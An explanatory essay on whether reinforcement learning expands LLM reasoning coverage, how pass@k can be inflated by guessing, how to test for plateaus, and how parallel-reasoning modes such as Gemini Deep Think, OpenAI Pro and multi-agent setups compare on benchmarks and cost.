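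In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't increase a model's reasoning capacity. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

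The coverage curves of the base and trained models can cross. Suppose training raises *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.3 to 0.8 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.0005 on another. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 12% chance of solving the second, so average coverage falls from 99.7% to 56%.

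Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model solved few problems that the base model had not solved, and that the base model already gave the trained model's solutions a high probability. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's written solutions had higher coverage than its own base model at every number of attempts.

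One cause of the narrow gains lies in the arithmetic of a common training method, GRPO. The method rates each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt fails, every reward and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt has a *p* = 0.02 chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time. The model therefore learns least from the problems it can solve only rarely.

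Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, reply that training has two stages. Early on, the model mostly samples solutions it already favours. Training makes those that succeed more likely, while a better but rarer solution stays rare. Once the favoured solution is nearly certain, its probability can hardly grow, and an occasional success by the rarer one can start to make that solution more likely. On this view, Yue and colleagues saw a decline because most experiments stop too early.

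The mathematics behind this covers the choice of a single token, and the demonstration uses a toy model with three possible actions, so applying it to long chains of thought is an extrapolation. Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO and with a variant, GRPO-N, which learns only from attempts that did worse than their group's average. GRPO-N makes failures less likely, and the probability they lose spreads over the alternatives. The percentages on two years of AIME follow.

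| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 73.3 | 9.2 | 46.7 |
| GRPO-N | 23.6 | 73.3 | 9.5 | 66.7 |

Ordinary training did not narrow coverage here. GRPO-N gained 20 points on AIME 2025, but that is six of the 30 problems, too few to support a strong conclusion.

A year later, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported wider coverage for five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they used up to 256 attempts per problem to find those a model could barely solve or not solve at all. They had the model study a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of those problems, then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised average pass@256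 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

Across the five models, the total number of problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 before training to 350 after. The trained models solved 226 problems that their base models had not, so they must also have failed on 38 that the base models had solved. The count for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training looks doubtful, because it is 86, while the same model's benchmark scores imply only 53 unsolved problems.

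The teacher's solutions brought in reasoning that the model had not produced, so the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation widens coverage. The main comparison includes no model trained on the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much each part contributed. There is still little evidence that a model can widen its coverage from its own attempts alone.

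### How much coverage comes from luck

All sides in this dispute rely on pass@256, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 answers is right, even if the reasoning behind that answer is wrong. Cai and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning does improve reasoning when the measure takes the chain of thought into account.

The problem is clearest with multiple-choice questions. Yao and colleagues included MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions that usually have ten options. The second column below is calculated for random guessing among ten options, and the other two are their measurements.

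| Attempts | Random guessing | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 28.1% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 55.1% | 62.4% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 78.1% | 76.9% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 91.6% | 83.7% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.6% |

From 16 attempts onward, a program that picked options at random would have covered at least as many questions as either model. The trained model's lower coverage at 256 attempts doesn't show that it lost any ability. It may give the same wrong answer every time, while the base model eventually picks every option.

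Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are harder to guess, but 256 random guesses per problem would still find the right answer to 22.6% of problems on average, or nearly seven out of 30. Several of Cai and colleagues' base models did no better. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B covered 16.7% of AIME 2024 and 10.0% of AIME 2025 after 256 attempts. After training, it covered 20.0% of AIME 2024, which is still below the guessing rate. Qwen3-8B's rise from 23.3% to 50.0% is too large for random guessing to explain.

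Those low scores are odd because the DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt. A tight output limit could have caused this by cutting off its answers. If so, some of the apparent widening may come from models that learned to finish within the limit.

To check whether right answers were just lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, it did so for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model did so for four out of six. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because an attempt has to pass a whole set of tests. Luck therefore doesn't fully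 explain why base models overtake trained ones, though it could account for much of the difference on a competition with 30 problems.

FrontierMath mostly avoids this weakness because its answers tend to be large integers or complicated expressions. A model can still reach a right answer without the intended reasoning. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

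### Curves that were still rising

Some curves had not flattened when the experiment ended. ChatGPT Agent was still gaining four points per doubling after 16 runs. In Yao and colleagues' test of GRPO-N on AIME 2025, the rise accelerated, from 34.2% at 32 attempts to 41.6%, 52.5% and then 66.7% at 256.

The acceleration probably doesn't mean that later attempts were more productive. If the experiment drew 256 samples per problem, a problem that the model solved exactly once counts as half solved at 128 attempts and fully solved at 256. Eight or nine such problems alone would produce the final jump. Some of those single correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since 256 random guesses per problem would solve nearly seven of the 30 problems.

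Graded proofs are better evidence, because a guess can't pass. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra that uses much more computation, answered nine correctly for $1,888, about 52 times as much. This suggests that more computation still helped, though a difference of two problems out of ten could be chance. ProofCouncil also organises and checks its attempts, so the gain may not come from volume alone.

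In the previous round, which used different problems, ProofCouncil answered seven correctly for $3,200, and the OpenAI model behind it answered five for $117. A single query to the newest model matched ProofCouncil's score for $36, about one-ninetieth of the cost. On a logarithmic chart of cost, the newest model's curve is further to the left, and anyone who combined the two rounds would mistake that shift for a benefit of more attempts.

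### A test for a plateau

A convincing claim that a model has reached a plateau starts with a sound estimate of coverage. If an experimenter draws *n* samples for a problem and *c* of them are right, the unbiased estimate for *k* attempts, which Yao and colleagues also use, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In the earlier example with eight runs and three right answers, there are 28 possible pairs of runs, and ten of them contain no right answer. The estimate for two attempts is therefore 18 ÷ 28, or 64%. Putting 3/8 into the ordinary coverage formula gives 61%, and that method is too low on average. The number of samples should be several times the largest *k* on the chart. When the two are equal, each problem counts as either 0 or 1, and one lucky success decides which.

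Token limits need attention before the runs begin, because a limit that cuts off long solutions caps the score however many attempts the model makes. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 ran out on 3% of the FrontierMath problems and scored 25%. When Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold for its 32 runs, GPT-5 never ran out and scored 29%. Some of that difference may be chance.

The runs should then cover several doublings of the number of attempts, and the experimenter should decide in advance what counts as flat, such as a gain of less than one point per doubling. The number of problems solved exactly once is a useful sign of whether the curve is still rising. Dividing it by the number of runs so far gives roughly the expected number of newly solved problems in the next run, a result that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20 runs have left ten problems with a single success each,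 the next run should add about half a problem, so the curve is not flat yet.

Curves with and without a ceiling can look alike over a short range, so it is best to leave the last doubling out of the fit and use it to check the predictions. The table shows this check for Epoch AI's two systems. Each prediction is in percentage points and uses only the earlier gains.

| Assumption about the gains | GPT-5, from 16 to 32 runs | ChatGPT Agent, from 8 to 16 runs |
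|---|---|---|
| They stay the same (no ceiling) | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| They shrink by a fixed amount | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| They shrink by a fixed factor | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Actual gain | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The straight line without a ceiling fails clearly. The fixed factor does best for both systems, which supports a cap of about 69% for ChatGPT Agent rather than the 55% that Epoch AI's method implies. The check is weaker than it looks because all the points on a curve come from the same runs. It also can't rule out a curve that keeps rising very slowly, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

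The experimenter then adds a guessing baseline to the same chart. For multiple-choice questions, the number of options determines the baseline. For other questions, the experimenter can estimate it by counting how often the model's answers to different problems match the correct answer, which accounts for the model's tendency to favour certain numbers. If coverage does not rise clearly above this baseline, someone needs to check the reasoning behind the rare successes.

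The problems that remain unsolved also need an audit, since errors in the answer key are concentrated among them. FrontierMath's error rate suggests that expert authors and an initial review are not enough to prevent such errors. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, but the later audit found errors in 42%.

A stronger model can serve as a control. If it solves the remaining problems within a few attempts and its reasoning is sound, the problems were valid and the plateau reflected the weaker model's limits. If it also fails, the problems may be faulty or too hard for both models. For GPT-5, the control would be to give both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5 corrected versions of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times.

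## Commercial modes that reason in parallel

Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's Pro models do extra reasoning on a single request and return one answer. The customer doesn't see the other attempts or how the system chose between them, so outsiders have to infer coverage and conversion from the final scores.

### What Google and OpenAI disclose

Google has given the most detail about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it launched in August 2025. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. Google also gave it more time to think and used reinforcement learning to encourage it to use the longer reasoning. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae of Google DeepMind on "parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other". Deep Think therefore seems closer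 to synthesizing several samples than to parallel sampling. It may also repeat the process, since 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* quotes a reference to "iterative rounds of reasoning" in the December 2025 version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 Pro as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the same phrase for GPT-5.5 Pro and confirms that its underlying model is the same as GPT-5.5's. The phrase does not specify whether the chains are independent.

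| Mode | What the developer has confirmed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Parallel computation, same model as the ordinary version |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro | Not covered by those two statements; parallel computation is an inference from GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Parallel computation, same model as the ordinary version |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Parallel chains that can combine, more time, extra training |
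| Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025 | Parallel reasoning about several hypotheses |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | A newer base model; the announcement and product page do not mention parallel reasoning |

Since GPT-5.6, Pro has been a mode that developers can switch on for an ordinary model. It uses more tokens at the same price per token, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Reasoning effort remains a separate setting. GPT-6 also supports pro mode, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*.

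None of these descriptions gives the number of chains, their length or the rule that produces the final answer. A higher score could therefore come from more chains, longer chains or better selection.

### Pro models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its 2026 table lists four OpenAI models in both versions. The best score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the gap between a model's two versions can also be expressed as time.

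| Model | Ordinary | Pro | Gap | Time for the index to rise as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 154.7 | 0.9 | 22 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 157.9 | 1.7 | 41 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 66 days |

In every case, the next ordinary model in the table scored higher than the previous Pro version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated March 5, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-5.4 Pro about seven weeks later. On this index, Pro mode offers the next model's performance weeks or a couple of months early.

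The gaps are small enough for measurement error to matter. If each score had an independent standard error of one point, the margin of error on a gap would be ±2.8 points, larger than any gap in the table. The real margin could be smaller, because a hard benchmark lowers both scores. The Pro version also scored higher all four times, which would happen only one time in sixteen if the mode made no difference. A small benefit is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

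It is harder to interpret why the gap grew from 0.5 to 2.7 points. OpenAI may have improved the mode or given it more computation, and differences between the benchmarks used could also contribute.

On a genomics benchmark, the benefit varies within one family of models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet* compares the three GPT-5.6 models at their highest ordinary effort with their Pro versions. The benchmark has 129 tasks, and a model passes a task only if it completes the whole analysis without errors and reaches the right answer.

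| Model | Ordinary | Pro | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.5% | 23.6% | 7.1 | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3% | 28.5% | 5.2 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 31.5% | 2.8 | 4% |

The weakest model gained the most. Terra Pro almost matched the ordinary Sol, so a customer could apparently get a similar result from either a better model or more computation. Which is cheaper depends on how many tokens each uses. The ordinary Sol used about 33,200 on average, but OpenAI's paper gives no figure for the Pro runs because, according to OpenAI, no comparable count was available.

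With one run per task and a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the margin of error on these gains would be about ±8 points. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so they probably average several runs. That would reduce the margin, but Sol's 2.8-point gain could still be due to chance.

### One Pro run against ten ordinary runs

Epoch AI's tests on the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 allow a more direct comparison. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 problems (38%) in one run, in which it had to submit one answer per problem. The ordinary GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" setting, also scored 18 of 48, but that figure is coverage, which counts every problem solved at least once in ten runs.

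If Pro ran ten chains like the ordinary model's and selected one answer, its conversion would be about 100%, which would be surprising because a majority vote usually fails on problems that the model solves only once in ten attempts. If it ran many more chains and they covered 45% of the problems, conversion would be 83%. If the chains were also longer or exchanged results, Pro could have solved problems that separate runs could not, and the comparison would no longer measure conversion.

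Some evidence suggests that Pro did more than select from a similar pool. Pro missed the new problem that the ordinary model solved in one of its ten runs. Because the totals are equal, Pro must also have solved at least one problem that the ordinary model failed in all ten runs. Pro's first-ever solution may have come more from research than from selection. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI concluded that the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

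The equal scores could also be a coincidence. With 48 problems, the margin of error on a single score of 38% is about ±14 points. GPT-5 Pro got equal scores in its two earlier runs but solved only four problems in both. Epoch AI did one of those runs by hand in the web app and the other through its usual test software, so the setup may explain part of the variation. Even so, the small overlap suggests that a single run misses some problems the mode can solve.

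Tier 4 also tests only mathematics with short final answers. A model can often check such an answer by a second calculation, but it may have no equally good way to choose between two legal briefs or two designs. Measuring conversion would require the individual chains behind Pro's answers. A more practical test would compare Pro with ordinary runs on several kinds of task, using the same total number of tokens for each.

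### How much of Deep Think's gain comes from the base model

Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Google had also changed the underlying model. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Deep Think's results.

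The better baseline is therefore Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), gives that model's scores on the same benchmarks. In the table, Humanity's Last Exam is the set of expert-level questions Cerebras also used, and MMMU-Pro tests reasoning about images and text. The last two columns give gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think, February 2026 | Gain from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Further gain with Deep Think |
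|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% | 46.0 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, search and code | 45.8% | 51.4% | 53.4% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 80.5% | 81.5% | −0.5 | 1.0 |

If Deep Think used the same version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that Google later released, the newer base model accounts for 86% of the improvement on ARC-AGI-2 and 63% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The remaining gains are still useful. On ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think solved about a third of the puzzles that the base model failed, judging by the difference in scores.

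The December version gives a second estimate, because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) reports a score of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 3.5 points above the base model. That is close to the 4.0-point difference in February. On ARC-AGI-2 the December version scored 45.1%, 14 points above the base model, but it could run code, which may explain part of the difference. Doshi, who manages products at Google, attributes the high scores to parallel reasoning, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the longer thinking time.

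The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* says the tiny difference on MMMU-Pro suggests that the upgrade mainly helps abstract reasoning. The difference may also be tiny because every chain misreads the same image, an error that more reasoning can't repair unless some chain detects it.

Google also reports large gains over Gemini 3 Pro on olympiads, such as 87.7% against 76.3% in physics theory. The model card has no Gemini 3.1 Pro scores for these competitions, so readers can't work out how much Deep Think added.

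Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyber security with and without Deep Think as part of its safety assessment. The results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable, even with a lot of computation, and the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google accounted for cost. This comparison is better controlled than those with Gemini 3 Pro because the base model is the same. A developer has less reason to exaggerate in a safety test than in an advertisement, though it may prefer a result that keeps the model below a danger threshold. The model card doesn't give the scores or the number of attempts.

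In an older test, parallel reasoning did not remove all errors. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Deep Think tried two difficult problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) ten times each and never solved either. Google commissioned the evaluation from Epoch AI, which kept editorial control.

One problem asks for the fewest attempts that guarantee a snail can cross a board with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the right number, 3, in four of the ten runs, but its proofs were completely wrong. In four other runs it answered 2022. On the second problem, nine of the ten runs gave the same wrong answer, so a vote among them would almost certainly have selected it. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so the test doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve these problems.

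Results from the 2025 IMO suggest that Deep Think does more than select among ordinary attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% in an evaluation that took the best of 32 attempts, while the public Deep Think scored 61%, according to Google. A version that reasoned for hours scored 83%, enough for a gold medal. But the scores come from different evaluations, and Deep Think had additional training. The two Deep Think versions may also differ in more than reasoning time, since Google calls the public one a "variation" of the other.

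### Open problems at $300 each

Few of these comparisons hold cost equal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that does. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems he considered important and difficult from the unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that software can check every step.

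GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved both problems again in every further attempt, ten out of ten in all, so its success was probably not luck. The other models had only one attempt each, so nobody knows how they would do with more.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

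| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300. The original budget would have stopped these attempts early, so repeating them under the same limit would not have helped. Repetition also mattered, because only four of the ten attempts at these problems succeeded. Epoch AI changed the budget, setup and number of attempts together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

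The cost rose much faster than the number of solutions. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or roughly $67,000 for each of the three additional problems if the total includes the benchmark run. The successful attempts cost no more than about $5,400, so almost all the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at the other 63 problems.

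Lean rejects wrong proofs, apart from rare software bugs, so picking out a correct attempt isn't the obstacle here. But writing in Lean makes each attempt harder. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Astra may therefore have had the right idea for some problems but run out of money while formalizing it.

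The unsolved problems aren't evidence of a plateau either. Most had two to five attempts, and even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

### Several agents on one task

A system can also divide a task among agents that each reason and use tools separately. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a root agent that starts subagents, which can start subagents of their own. By default, up to three work at the same time. OpenAI's *Builder's guide to GPT-5.6* claims that this brings faster completion and "higher intelligence" on complex tasks that can run in parallel. The subagents pursue separate objectives and return their output to the main agent, which combines it. ChatGPT's "ultra" setting works the same way.

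OpenAI recommends several agents for work that "divide[s] cleanly into independent workstreams". It advises against them for short tasks and for work in which agents would have to change the same resource, such as one file.

On October 16, 2026, OpenAI began offering parallel agents to some GPT-6 Pro subscribers. Reports differ on how the agents share the work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026), several agents work on the same request at the same time, and the user can then review the results. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई ने चैटजीपीटी प्रो को किया अपग्रेड* instead describes agents that handle different parts of one large task.

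The difference affects both speed and accuracy. Suppose a task has four independent parts, and an agent takes 15 minutes to do each one and gets it right 90% of the time.

| Arrangement | Time | Total work | Chance of a completely right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 60 min | 60 agent-minutes | 66% |
| Four agents do one part each | 15 min | 60 agent-minutes | 66% |
| Four agents each do everything | 60 min | 240 agent-minutes | 99% that at least one is right |

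Dividing the work makes it four times as fast but no more accurate. Repeating it costs four times as much and makes it much more likely that at least one result is right, but the user still has to recognise which one. The table leaves out the time needed to plan the work and combine the results.

Real agents may become more or less accurate when they divide a task. A subagent working on one part could do better because it has less text to read and fewer earlier mistakes to build on. But it may lack information that another agent has found, and the main agent may accept a subagent's error without checking it.

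A controlled experiment would compare a single agent, a team that divides the task and a set of independent agents, all with the same model, tools and total tokens. It would include tasks that divide easily and tasks that don't, and measure accuracy separately from time. Amar Ujala reports that one user completed a large audit in 25 minutes with three agents, but doesn't say how long a single agent would have taken or how many errors the result contained.
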